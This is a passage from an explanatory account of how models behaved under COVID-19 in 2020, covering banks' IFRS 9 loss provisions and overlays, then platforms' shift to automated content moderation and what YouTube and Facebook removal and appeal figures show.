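Tripling next year's default rate adds only £8 million, while assuming that the rate never comes down again adds about £25 million to the lifetime figure. On 1 April 2020, Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Central Bank's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks that the way banks extend a short-term GDP forecast over the remaining life of their loans may affect provisions more than the immediate shock does (Enria, 2020, *IFRS 9 in the context of the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic*).

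Provisions also reduce a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If a bank must hold £1 of capital for every £10 it lends, raising provisions from £4 million to £57 million reduces the amount it can lend by roughly £500 million, ignoring tax. If many banks had made the same calculation in the same week, they could have caused a credit shortage that neither banks' nor borrowers' finances justified.

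### Two signals that misled in opposite directions

Default estimates were highly sensitive to the economy. On 4 December, Enria reported in *Identification and measurement of credit risk in the context of the coronavirus* (Enria, 2020) that in the models the ECB had examined, a 3% fall in GDP tripled the probability of default on average. He also treated a tripling of risk since the bank made the loan as a sensible backstop for moving it to Stage 2. Together, these figures suggest that a 3% fall in GDP could bring a typical loan, and with it a whole portfolio, to the threshold for Stage 2.

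In June 2020, the ECB forecast that euro area GDP would fall by nearly 9% that year. If each 3% fall tripled the risk, a loan with a 1% chance of default would then have a 27% chance. The equations in real credit models flatten out before that point, but their developers had few years like 2020 in the data, so the result depended mostly on the shape of the curve they had chosen.

In earlier recessions, a fall in GDP led to job losses, then lost income, then missed payments. In 2020, wage subsidies and extra benefits weakened the link between job losses and lost income, while payment holidays weakened the link between lost income and missed payments. The same rise in unemployment now went with a different default rate, which is an example of concept drift. Three days after the British lockdown began, Sam Woods, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England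 that supervises banks' soundness, warned in *Covid-19* (Woods, 2020) that a temporary loss of income would not necessarily have the consequences it had in the past. He added that there had not been time for this to feed through to lenders' models.

Payment records, by contrast, understated credit risk. A borrower on a payment holiday did not fall 30 days behind, so the usual trigger for moving a loan to Stage 2 did not apply. A bank that relied on its economic forecasts would have expected too many defaults, while one that waited for missed payments would have expected too few. A bank using both could not count on the errors cancelling out, because the forecasts raised default estimates for all borrowers and the payment records did not show which ones would be in trouble once the holidays ended.

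### Overlays

Banks dealt with this mainly through overlays, which are manual adjustments to a model's output. A bank can adjust an input to the final sum, for example by raising the probability of default for hotels, or add an amount directly to the total. *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), by the consultancy d-fine, also lists less visible methods, such as writing an additional economic scenario or changing the weights.

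Suppose the bank with the £1 billion book has few missed payments, and its model still gives a provision of £4 million. Its credit officers know that 15% of the lending went to people working in hotels, restaurants and airlines, most of them on payment holidays. They can't tell which of them will fail to repay, so they move the whole £150 million to Stage 2 and assume the default rates in the table's third row. The lifetime loss on these loans is £4.7 million, of which the model's total already includes £0.6 million. The overlay is therefore about £4.1 million, which roughly doubles the provision.

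An overlay can also reduce a provision. If the same bank's model had produced a provision of £57 million without allowing for wage subsidies, and its officers thought the subsidies would prevent half of the defaults, they would subtract £28 million. Actual figures varied widely between banks. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for supervisors, told accountants in a January 2022 presentation that overlays could have a material effect on the final provision.

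### Supervisors in the spring of 2020

Four sets of officials wrote to banks about expected losses within about a month. They agreed on the essentials.

On 27 March 2020, the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes IFRS 9, published a note, *IFRS 9 and covid-19* (2020), telling companies not to go on applying their existing methods "mechanically". IAS Plus' *IASB publishes statement on IFRS 9 and COVID-19* (2020) stressed that the note changed none of the standard's requirements. Under the note, giving payment holidays to a whole class of borrowers should not automatically move all of their loans to Stage 2. If a bank could not reflect the pandemic and government support in its models, it would have to consider overlays.

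Woods had written a day earlier. He expected most of any large change in provisions at the end of March to come from overlays, and asked for high-quality governance of them. He advised against treating payment holidays as a warning sign because lenders were granting them without investigating borrowers' circumstances, so a holiday was weak evidence of whether someone would repay over the life of a loan. Woods was plainly more worried at that point about excessive provisions than about inadequate ones. He told banks that a significant overstatement could lead them to tighten credit unnecessarily, and that most forecasts should return to the long-term trend much faster than usual. In June, with the first holidays about to end, the PRA wrote again to explain that banks should count days in arrears from the revised payment schedule, according to Financial Institutions News' *Covid-19* (2020).

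Enria's April letter had the same purpose. He told banks to anchor their forecasts on the ECB's March projections, but the data in those projections stopped at the end of February, before the lockdowns, so banks were to update them using their own judgement. The ECB would not object if they assumed that the economy would rebound within 2020. He also allowed a bank to recognise lifetime losses on a portion of a portfolio without identifying the individual loans, much as in the hotel example.

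The Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank capital, told banks in *Measures to reflect the impact of Covid-19* (2020) to take state support into account when they estimated losses, and to leave payment holidays out of the count of overdue days. It also let governments allow banks to add back to their capital up to 100% of a defined part of their expected-loss provisions in 2020 and 2021, then phase out this relief over three years. This meant a bank could report a large expected loss without having to lend less. US regulators offered similar relief for up to two years on the American version of expected-loss accounting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virus Impact Won't Derail International Bad Debt Rules*.

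Banks welcomed this approach. Their lobby group, the European Banking Federation, argued in its *EBF Letter* (2020) that the pandemic was a temporary humanitarian crisis that need not become a financial one. Banks had an interest in smaller provisions, but low defaults on household loans over the next two years mostly supported their argument.

### Judgement, or room to manage earnings

Enria took a firmer tone in December, after the ECB found that practices differed widely between banks. Some had taken a "wait and see" approach while the usual triggers were not working. Others had loosened the thresholds for moving loans to Stage 2, or built economic forecasts into their provisions in a biased way. He told banks not to stabilise provisions artificially, and not to choose in advance how many loans should move to Stage 2 and then work backwards. He asked every bank to reply by the end of January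 2021.

There is some tension between the two letters. In April Enria had called it crucial to reduce "inappropriate volatility" in banks' accounts, and a bank that smoothed its provisions could reasonably claim to have followed instructions. But forecasters knew much more by December, so banks then had less excuse for relying on long-term averages.

The invented figures illustrate the risk that banks would use overlays to manage their profits. Suppose the bank earns £100 million before provisions and its auditors would accept any provision between the last two rows of the table. It can then report a profit anywhere from £43 million to £69 million without breaking a rule. If it chooses the larger provision in a year when everyone expects bad results, it can release the money later, and the release will look like an improvement in its business. Supervisors' complaints about bias don't prove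 that banks did this deliberately, but they do show that outsiders had trouble telling whether an overlay reflected careful judgement or the bank's convenience. The EBA (2021) concluded that the pandemic had pushed IFRS 9 models "outside their boundaries" and that the resulting overlays had led to divergent provisions.

The argument for overlays is that a bank's alternatives in March 2020 were worse. It could have published the output of a model that did not account for wage subsidies, or altered the model in a hurry, which would have involved just as much judgement and made it harder to see. Choosing a weight of 40% instead of 20% for the worst scenario is also a judgement made by a few people in a meeting. An overlay at least appears as a separate amount, with a reason that an auditor can question.

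The usefulness of an overlay depends heavily on whether anyone later checks the reason for it. In the hotel example, the bank assumed that 3% of the £150 million would default in the first year. A year later, it can count the defaults among those borrowers and see whether the overlay was informative. An overlay of "£4 million for uncertainty" can't be checked in this way. Enria's conditions in December partly addressed this problem. Overlays had to move in the same direction as verifiable evidence, such as economic data, and banks had to document them. Managers could override a model only for a small part of the loan book and for a limited time. Checking seems to have lagged behind, however. When the EBA looked again in November 2023, it still wanted banks to reduce the "high degree of judgment" in setting overlays and to invest more in comparing forecasts with outcomes.

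### What became of the overlays

In 2021 the European Banking Authority (EBA) did not know how long overlays would last. It wanted supervisors to monitor whether banks built the pandemic's effects into their models and how many overlays remained. Two years later it found that overlays were becoming an integral part of how banks estimated losses.

The practice continued after public support had dealt with the immediate threat to borrowers. Banks then faced an energy shock, war, inflation and higher interest rates, and models fitted to data from the 2010s had little information about any of these. The ECB reviewed how banks were allowing for such risks, and its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) repeated the review using the same banks' accounts for the end of 2023. According to KPMG (2024), the second review found some progress, but many banks were making too little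 provision for these new risks, or none, which was almost the reverse of Woods's worry in 2020.

The ECB has made such risks a priority for 2026 to 2028, according to d-fine, which sells advice on the subject. Banks may well have released most of the money they set aside for COVID-19, since few of the feared defaults occurred while relief lasted. But the temporary adjustment of March 2020 has become a regular part of their accounts and now covers different risks.

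### Pandemic data in capital models

Overlays addressed losses over the next few years. The data from 2020 and 2021 created a longer-term problem for the internal ratings-based models that large banks use to calculate how much capital they need. These models estimate the default rate of each group of borrowers as an average over good and bad years, but pandemic relief had kept repayments strong in a very bad year for the economy.

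Suppose a group of borrowers defaulted at 2% a year for ten years and at 1% in 2020 and 2021. The average over the twelve years falls to 1.83%, and the bank would need less capital, although nothing suggests its borrowers have become safer. If the missing defaults were only delayed and all arrive in 2022, the rate that year is 4% and the average returns to 2%. If they never arrive, a bank that leaves out 2020 and 2021 overstates the average default rate by about 9%.

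In its *Principles that should be applied in ensuring representativeness of the IRB-relevant data* (2022), the EBA asked banks to postpone any reduction in their long-run default rates until they were sufficiently sure that the fall in defaults was lasting and not caused by pandemic relief. It gave the same advice about the share of debt lost in a default. The two are linked because a firm kept alive by a guaranteed loan may default later and repay less when it does.

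These principles deliberately required banks to hold back evidence that would lower their capital requirements, but not evidence that would raise them. This biases default rate estimates, and a bank could fairly object that it would never get the full benefit of a good year. The EBA's choice still makes sense for a capital requirement, because holding slightly too much capital reduces a bank's profit, while holding too little may cause it to fail.

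The EBA also told banks to treat low default rates as a sign of unrepresentative data where payment holidays or state guarantees had covered a significant share of a portfolio. Wage subsidies and tax relief did not automatically make the data unrepresentative, because governments had used them in earlier crises, but a scheme introduced for the first time in the pandemic could be a warning sign. Low defaults might therefore pass as normal in Germany, which had long subsidised short-time work, but need investigation in a country that first did so in the pandemic.

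The remaining principles concerned the inputs. If a group's estimated risk had dropped sharply since the end of 2019, the bank had to find out why, and whether the data used to build the model contained similar values. If the data did not, and the model no longer separated good borrowers from bad, the bank had to consider rebuilding the model. In the meantime, it could treat the unusual values as missing. The bank did not have to do anything if it could show that the improvement predicted repayment equally well with and without the pandemic data. For the cardholder who used her stimulus payment to reduce her balance, that test would show whether a lower balance still predicted repayment as well as it had in 2018.

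When a bank estimates the level of risk, it must keep every year in its data, including the two pandemic years, correct for anything unusual about each year, and add a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The EBA accepted that a developer may choose a different sample when building a model to rank borrowers, much as Tan left out American mortgages from 2017 to 2019.

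## What platforms did when reviewers were sent home

While banks were adding human judgement to their models, the largest online platforms lost much of their human review within a week. On 16 March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter announced that they would rely more on automated systems because many of the people who reviewed posts and videos would no longer be coming to the office. The models had not changed, but people would now review far fewer of the flagged cases before the platform acted.

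### The usual path of a flagged post

Platforms normally found suspect posts through user reports or through models that scanned new material and gave high scores to likely violations, such as nudity, hate speech or terrorist propaganda. YouTube's model usually sent a flagged video to one of more than 10,000 human moderators for a final decision (Tubefilter, 2020). Facebook had for years let software act first on spam, but it left many harder decisions to people.

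Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, said on a press call in August 2020 that automated systems learn from each reviewer's decision and use it to find similar or identical posts (Facebook published the transcript). One judgement can therefore affect many posts. According to a letter that Facebook (2020) sent to a UK parliamentary committee, in April 2020 the company put warning labels on about 50 million posts about COVID-19 based on roughly 7,500 articles by fact-checkers, which works out to some 6,700 posts per article.

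Reviewers also caught the models' mistakes. YouTube disclosed in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that its reviewers clear millions of videos every quarter that its automated systems had flagged. Google, YouTube's parent company, explained in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that it deliberately set these systems to pick out content that "may violate" its policies. A low cutoff is sensible if a person checks each flagged video, because a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of the reviewer's time. Without the reviewer, the same model with the same cutoff deletes videos that break no rules along with those that do.

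### Why the work could not go home

Just before the closures, contractors who reviewed Facebook posts were asking to work from home. The Intercept (2020) reported on 12 March that a manager had told them Facebook didn't allow it "due to the content we review". Four days later Facebook announced it would send all its contract reviewers home by the end of the week on full pay, although many would not be able to do their normal jobs from home.

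Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the reasons to reporters on 18 March, in a call that Facebook transcribed. Some reviewers spent their days reviewing content about suicide and self-harm. In the office, the company could provide counselling and training, and make people take breaks. It could not easily enforce this in contractors' homes, particularly because other firms employed them and Facebook had to negotiate the new arrangements with those firms. Some review queues also contained users' personal data. Rosen later added that people can't easily look at very graphic material with their families around them.

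Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, an analysis from that spring, also mentioned a practical obstacle, the lack of suitable computers and software. Review sites were in several countries, including the United States, India and Spain, according to BBC's *Coronavirus*, so moving work from a closed site to an open one wouldn't have helped for long.

It is hard to say how much review capacity disappeared. In a letter to Parliament dated 14 May, Facebook said that around half of its roughly 35,000 safety and security staff directly reviewed content. In a letter to the US senator Mike Lee that September, it gave the number of reviewers as about 15,000, or about 43% of 35,000, though the difference may be only rounding. Neither letter gives the number of reviewers at work in each week of March and April, which would be more useful. In the May letter, Facebook acknowledged that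 the workforce was smaller than on 1 February and that most reviewers could by then work from home. When a reporter asked in August whether human review had fallen by a half or a third, Rosen replied that the company had no exact numbers and that a headcount would mislead anyway, since a reviewer at home could not take on every kind of content.

### Two ways to be wrong

YouTube let its automated systems remove more videos on their own, knowing that some of those videos would be harmless. The alternative was to scale back those systems and act only on as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check. That would have kept its decisions accurate but left up more videos that broke the rules. YouTube called the option it chose over-enforcement and the alternative under-enforcement.

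As a hypothetical example, suppose a model flags 100,000 videos a day, of which 60,000 break the rules, and the platform can now review only 30,000. Suppose also that 90% of the flagged videos in the half the model scores higher are violations, compared with only 30% in the lower half.

| What the platform does | Violations left up | Legitimate videos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews 30,000 at random, leaves the rest up | 42,000 | 0 |
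| Removes everything flagged | 0 | 40,000 |
| Removes the higher-scoring half, reviews 30,000 of the rest | 6,000 | 5,000 |

The third row is clearly the best of these, and it resembles what the platforms did, since none of them switched off its models or stopped reviewing. But it depends on the scores separating the two halves well, which is hard to achieve for posts whose meaning depends on context and hard to confirm when few people are available to check.

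Under the cutoff rule from card payments, a platform that considers missing a harmful video very serious should set a low cutoff for automatic removal, accepting that it will also remove many legitimate videos. YouTube followed this logic for violent extremism and child safety, where it accepted lower accuracy than in other areas. It admitted that the videos removed for child safety would include dares and challenges posted innocently.

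YouTube also made wrongful removals less harmful to creators. A removal can normally bring a strike, and several strikes can close a channel. When it announced the change in March, YouTube promised not to issue strikes for videos that no person had reviewed unless it had high confidence that they broke the rules. (In August it described the standard as "very high confidence".) If missing a harmful video does 9 units of harm, a wrongful removal does 1, and a wrongful removal with a strike does 3, then removing a video is justified when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 25% with strikes, or 10% without them. Dropping the strikes therefore made it easier to justify removing more videos.

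Appeals were supposed to further reduce the harm from mistaken removals, but YouTube warned that they would take longer, and a video about that week's news is of little use if it is restored a month later.

In its March announcement, YouTube also said that videos nobody had reviewed might, in some cases, not appear in search results, on the homepage or in recommendations. This measure has had less attention. It is fairly mild treatment for a doubtful video, since anyone with the link can still watch it. But a creator whose video is missing from recommendations may never find out, and so has no reason to appeal. The mistake is then missing from the error figures, just as a lender's figures miss the applicants it wrongly turned down.

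### Facebook and Twitter

Facebook first announced on the evening of 16 March that it would prioritize imminent harm and rely more on automatic detection elsewhere. It did not expect users to notice much, although it said responses might be slower and mistakes more common. Three days later, in the same running log of its pandemic measures, Facebook told users that it expected to make more mistakes, that some of their reports would wait longer than usual and that it would not get to others at all. It also mostly stopped giving removed posts a second review.

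Facebook moved the most sensitive work, on suicide and self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism, from contractors to its own employees. Some of these employees knew the work because they normally trained and managed the contractors. Zuckerberg worried that isolation would lead to more depression, so he wanted more people on suicide prevention. He said openly that this would leave fewer people for other categories. By May the priorities also included live video and false claims about COVID-19 cures, treatments and the availability of essential services.

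Facebook publishes, for each kind of violation, the share of the posts it acts on that its systems found before any user reported them. On the call Zuckerberg suggested that the gaps would be larger in categories where this share was lower. He put it at 98% or 99% for terrorism, so he did not expect to miss much more there in the short run.

The share of removed posts that Facebook detected before a user reported them is a reasonable guide to which categories depended on user reports, but it does not measure accuracy. If Facebook removed 500 of 1,000 terrorist posts, 490 after automatic detection and 10 after a report, the published share would be 98%, although half the posts would still be up. The figure also does not count legitimate posts that the system took down by mistake.

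Zuckerberg also conceded that over a longer period the training of the systems "degrades", which is another example of concept drift. People trying to evade the rules keep changing their phrasing, and ordinary users invent slang and jokes, so a model needs a steady supply of fresh decisions from reviewers. In spring 2020 the rules were changing as well. Twitter widened its definition of harm to cover posts that went against official health guidance, and Facebook was removing a growing list of false claims about the virus. When a rule was only days old, there could be few past cases to learn from, as with the new benefit programmes.

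Facebook left up ordinary posts that nobody had time to review, but it was more cautious with advertising. It expected to reject more legitimate advertisements by mistake. It also warned publishers that it could not approve all the videos and articles they hoped to earn money from, because each had to be reviewed for its suitability for advertisers. Those still waiting for review earned nothing. Withholding advertising costs Facebook some revenue, but it avoids the embarrassment of a company's advertisement appearing beside something vile.

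On 16 March, Twitter (2020) announced that it was using more automation against abusive and manipulative content. Because automated systems can miss context, it said it would not permanently suspend any account based on their decisions alone, and would look for places to add human checks where they would help most. Automated systems could still take many other actions, so the promise did not protect people from less serious mistakes.

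Twitter was stricter than YouTube and Facebook about penalizing accounts without human review. YouTube allowed its systems to issue strikes without human review when their confidence level was high enough. Facebook said on 19 March that it would rely more on automation for tasks that included disabling accounts. Facebook users had also lost second reviews, so they had the least protection of the three if the software wrongly removed them.

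Some measures did not require a model or a reviewer to judge whether individual posts were false. According to Lawfare's analysis, Pinterest limited search results about the coronavirus to material from recognised health organisations. Such a rule also excludes accurate posts by anyone else, and it only works for subjects on which people broadly agree whom to trust.

### Objections at the time

In *As content moderators go home, content could go down* (2020), WITNESS, a human rights group that trains people to record abuses on video, objected that automated removals were unreliable. Its concern is easiest to see in the category where YouTube had lowered its standards furthest. A film of an atrocity may contain the same flags, weapons and bodies whether the killers posted it to recruit followers or a witness posted it as evidence. A reviewer can often work out why it was posted, but models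 in 2020 often could not.

Lawfare's analysis accepted that the platforms had little choice, quoting the moderation researcher Sarah Roberts, who argued that a platform without the automated tools would fill up with spam and become unusable. But it pointed out that platforms choose between kinds of error every day, and had made a similar choice after the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, when they wanted to quickly remove copies of the killer's livestream. The pandemic had mainly forced them to admit to making such choices. Companies that usually presented AI to lawmakers as a solution were now warning everyone about its mistakes. The article urged them to keep their data on the change and let outside researchers study it.

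In spring 2020, platforms shifted moderation decisions from people to models almost overnight, for reasons unrelated to the models' quality. Measuring the results would have been a valuable experiment, and as with the card firms' control group, a random sample would have been enough. If people had reviewed a few hundred of each week's automatic removals, YouTube could have estimated precision to within about five percentage points. YouTube published no such estimate for that spring.

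### How Facebook's new queue worked

Facebook's most lasting change was to the order in which reviewers saw posts. Social Media Today reported that reviewers had previously worked through posts roughly in the order they arrived. This gave user reports a lot of influence, because reporting a post put it in the queue. Facebook was already working on a replacement for this system when the pandemic began, and Rosen said the work then sped up.

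Under the new system, software merges the posts that users have reported with those that its models have detected, removes duplicates, and ranks the rest. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), by two Facebook managers, lists the main ranking factors as virality, the severity of the harm and the likelihood that the post breaks a rule. If the system rates a violation as nearly certain, it may remove the post without human review. People review the less certain cases in order of rank.

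VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*, an account of a company briefing that November, describes how the software estimated some of these factors. To predict virality, Facebook trained a model on past posts and the views they collected over time. The model also considered current trends and the post's privacy settings, since posts visible only to friends do not spread far. Severity depended largely on the category, with suicide, terrorism and child exploitation ranked above spam. Rosen gave live video as an example of content that reviewers must reach quickly, but said a written post hinting at imminent suicide would also rank very high.

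To estimate how likely a post was to break its rules, Facebook used a method it called whole post integrity embeddings. The software converts a post's text, images, sound and comments into lists of numbers, with similar posts getting similar numbers. Other models then compare these numbers with past violations in each category. One component, a language model called XLM-R, was trained on web pages in about 100 languages. Facebook claimed that a reviewer's decision in one language would therefore improve detection in others, which would be especially useful when reviewers were scarce. Models were still less accurate than people at identifying hateful memes, whose meaning often lies in the combination of a picture and its caption. When Facebook released a test of such memes, the best model got 64.7% right and people got 85%.

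Facebook has not published how it combines the three factors. The most obvious way is to multiply them, which gives a rough figure for the harm that a review could prevent. Here are four invented posts, with severity on a scale from 1 to 100:

| Post | How it reached the queue | Severity | Expected further views | Chance of violation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam link | User report, 9:00 | 1 | 500 | 90% | 450 |
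| Insult aimed at a classmate | User report, 9:10 | 10 | 60 | 50% | 300 |
| Video of a false cure | Model, 9:20 | 40 | 50,000 | 60% | 1,200,000 |
| Hint of suicide | User report, 9:30 | 100 | 80 | 40% | 3,200 |

If there is time for only two reviews, the ranking is better than a chronological queue because reviewers see the false cure and the hint of suicide instead of the spam link and the insult. Another advantage is that the false cure enters the queue before any user has reported it.

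But multiplication can rank posts badly. If the spam link were heading for 50,000 views, its product would be 45,000 and it would rank above the suicide post, even though the danger to the person who wrote that post doesn't depend on how many people read it. So any workable version needs a rule that puts some categories first whatever their reach. Ryan Barnes, a Facebook product manager quoted by NDTV, described the aim as "prioritising real-world imminent harm above all", which suggests that Facebook had such a rule.

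The insult comes last, which is a weakness of the approach. King and Gotimer gave bullying as an example of content that needs human judgement, because so much depends on the context. Yet bullying often happens in front of a small audience, so a ranking based on reach will tend to put it near the bottom. King and Gotimer acknowledged that reviewers would be less likely to look at less severe reports that few people were seeing or sharing. Ranking by reach also favours one widely seen post over many small ones. A hundred differently worded posts with 500 views each do about as much harm as one with 50,000, but each counts for a hundredth as much in the ranking, and removing duplicates helps only when the copies are nearly the same.

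The old queue had not served people who reported posts especially well either. In a study published in January 2020, before the changes, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported more than 300 posts that appeared to break Facebook's hate speech rules, and Facebook removed only about half. Under the new queue, Facebook could at least explain its inaction. When the Wall Street Journal asked about violent posts that had stayed up, the company admitted that much of the material would have had low priority because it was unlikely to spread.

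At the November briefing, Barnes also told reporters that all violations still received "some substantial human review". This seems to conflict with King and Gotimer's description of automatic removal in near-certain cases. She may have meant that people had reviewed examples of every kind of violation, or earlier copies of the same post.

A ranked queue also affects what the models learn. If reviewers mostly see severe and fast-spreading posts, the models get few new examples of anything else. King and Gotimer wrote that reviewers would spend more time measuring and training the automated systems. This could correct the problem if some of the posts they check come from a random sample. In the second quarter of 2020, however, Facebook prioritized removing harmful posts over some of this measurement, and could not calculate how common violations were in areas such as graphic violence.

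### The spam filter fault of 17 March

On 17 March, the day after Facebook announced that it would send its reviewers home, users found that the site was deleting their links to coronavirus articles from established news organisations and labelling them as spam. Many people linked the deletions to the announcement. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, speculated on Twitter that this might be the start of machine learning going wrong with less human oversight.

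Rosen replied the same day, also on Twitter, that the cause was a bug in an anti-spam system and was unrelated to the changes to the reviewing workforce. He later wrote that the company had restored all the posts, and that a fault in an automated system that removes links to abusive websites had taken down posts on every subject, not just the virus. Facebook's log of its pandemic measures has entries for 17 March about grants for small businesses and fact-checkers, but none about the fault.

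Rosen's explanation is plausible. Facebook had said it would send reviewers home over the course of that week, so the move had barely started on the Tuesday. Software had also acted first on spam for years, so the filter would probably have deleted the same links even with all reviewers working. If the filter had been reacting to the sudden flood of coronavirus news, the damage should have been concentrated in that news, but Rosen described it as general. All of this rests on the company's word, because no outsider examined the filter. A full staff handling appeals might also have spotted the problem sooner, although journalists noticed within hours that their own articles were disappearing.

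Rosen did not say how many posts the filter had removed. The removals took place in the first quarter of 2020, which people later used as the baseline for comparisons with the months when reviewers were at home.

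## What the removal and appeal figures show

YouTube and Facebook publish quarterly counts of the videos and posts they remove. April to June 2020 was the first full quarter in which they worked without most of their usual reviewers, and both published their figures for it that August. The counts give a good idea of how much each company removed, but it is harder to work out how many removals were mistakes, and Facebook had stopped collecting some of the data that would have helped.

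### YouTube's first and second quarters

The removal totals below come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeal counts from the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline (2020), and the reinstatement rates (the share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed) from YouTube.

| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
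| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Reinstatement rate | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |

The last figure comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The figure beside it is 25% of the first quarter's appeals.

YouTube wrote that it had removed "more than double" the previous quarter's number, but "nearly double" is the safer description, since 11.4 million is about 1.9 times 6.1 million. TheWrap gives 5.6 million for the first quarter, which would make the ratio 2.04. YouTube may have used that count, or the figure may be TheWrap's error, since TheWrap also writes "nearly twice". Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* (2025), a log of corrections to the published data, lists no revision to the 6.1 million or 11.4 million total.

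The starting point of 6.1 million was also low, about two million below normal according to WARC (2020), a marketing research company. YouTube had removed about 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Digitális Szabadság's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020), an article on a Hungarian government website. Removals in the second quarter of 2020 were 27% higher than that. People stuck at home may also have uploaded more videos, which would raise the count even if the software worked as before.

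These totals exclude videos that disappeared because YouTube closed the whole channel. In the first quarter it closed 2.0 million channels, which removed another 51.5 million videos, so individual removals were only about a tenth of all videos removed. The number of channel closures hardly changed in the second quarter, and more than 90% of them were for spam, scams or misleading content.

Roughly half or more of the extra removals came from the two areas where YouTube had knowingly accepted lower accuracy. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* gives 3.8 million removals for child safety, and TheWrap gives 921,000 for violent extremism, up from about 260,000. YouTube said that removals in these areas had more than tripled. If so, the two areas accounted for at least 3.1 million of the 5.3 million increase. TheWrap reports that child safety removals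 only doubled, which would make their combined share a little under half.

### How many removals were mistakes

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of the 11.4 million removed. This is roughly the minimum error rate, because people reviewed those videos again and decided they should not have been removed. It is not exact, because owners have 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, so some of the videos reinstated in the second quarter had been removed in March. The reviewers who hear appeals can also be wrong.

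The 50% reinstatement rate covers only the owners who appealed, fewer than three in every hundred. Someone who uploads hundreds of spam videos expects to lose them and rarely bothers to complain, whereas a parent whose video of a birthday party has disappeared might. Successful appeals are therefore probably much more common than wrong removals. How much more common depends on the share of wronged owners who appealed, which YouTube could not observe:

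| Share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appealed | Videos wrongly removed | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 161,000 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 322,000 | 2.8% |
| 25% | 644,000 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 14% |
| 2.85% | 5.6 million | 50% |

It is hard to believe the last row's assumption that owners of harmless videos were no more likely to appeal than spammers, or the first row's assumption that every wronged owner appealed. Three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, according to MyJoyOnline, and many of their owners may not have noticed or cared. A figure between 3% and 15% seems most plausible, but it depends on a guess about how willing people were to complain.

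The change in the error rate between the two quarters is easier to estimate. Reinstated videos rose from 0.68 to 1.41 per 100 removals. If owners of wrongly removed videos were as likely to appeal as before, the error rate roughly doubled. But failed appeals fell from 2.04 to 1.44 per 100 removals, so people whose videos did break the rules became about 30% less likely to appeal. One likely reason is that YouTube had stopped issuing strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed, so owners had less to gain by appealing. If owners of wrongly removed videos also became about 30% less likely to appeal, the error rate nearly tripled. Removals also increased, so the number of harmless videos taken down rose about fourfold on the first assumption and five- or sixfold on the second.

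Owners appealed almost exactly as often per removal as before, so the doubling of appeals, which much of the press coverage emphasised, is not very informative. But owners were right more often when they appealed.

A later quarter in Google's *Transparency Report* shows how much the reinstatement rate can differ from the error rate. YouTube removed 9,456,987 videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated 72,301 videos. The reinstatement rate was only 15%, compared with 25% in early 2020, but the floor on the error rate was slightly higher, at 0.76% of removals, because owners appealed nearly twice as often.

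A random sample of removals would give an error rate that doesn't depend on whether owners appealed. Suppose YouTube had drawn 1,000 of the 11.4 million removals at random and reviewers had found that 60 of them broke no rule. The estimated error rate would be 6%, give or take 1.5 percentage points, or between about 510,000 and 850,000 wrong removals. At five minutes a video, reviewing the sample would take 83 hours. Separate samples for child safety and violent extremism would have shown how much accuracy YouTube had given up in those categories. To learn how many violations its systems missed, YouTube would also have needed a much larger sample of videos still on the site, because few of those break the rules.

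Errors in the underlying records could also move the floor. In June 2020 Google corrected its reinstatement figures for the end of 2019, which had wrongly included some videos that stayed down. Before the correction, Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) had reported 108,779 appeals and 23,471 reinstatements out of 5.9 million removals for that quarter, a floor of 0.4%. The corrected floor must be lower, so the rise in reinstatements had probably begun before the reviewers went home.

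### Facebook and Instagram by category

YouTube's removals rose in most areas that mattered. Facebook's figures moved in both directions. They count content actioned, meaning items the company removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on. The table combines figures from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020):

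| Content actioned | Facebook, Q1 | Facebook, Q2 | Instagram, Q1 | Instagram, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | about 1 million | 479,400 |
| Violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 2.8 million | 3.1 million |
| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 808,900 | 3.3 million |
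| Terrorism | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | 440,600 | 388,800 |

In March, Zuckerberg expected the biggest gaps in categories where software found a smaller share of the posts before users reported them. That prediction was inaccurate. Software had found more than 90% of the suicide and self-injury posts that Facebook acted on, yet the number Facebook acted on fell by 46%. For bullying, software's share was below 16%, but the number of posts acted on rose from 2.3 to 2.4 million.

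Who made the decision after the software found a post was a better guide to the change in removals. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) explained that Facebook relied heavily on people to review suicide, self-injury and child exploitation content. Reviewers' decisions in these areas also helped the software find identical or nearly identical copies, so sending reviewers home reduced removals by more than the number of posts they would have removed themselves. Hypothetically, if each decision led to the removal of nine copies, sending home a reviewer who would have removed 100 posts would mean 1,000 fewer removals. Facebook would have recorded most of those removals as found by software.

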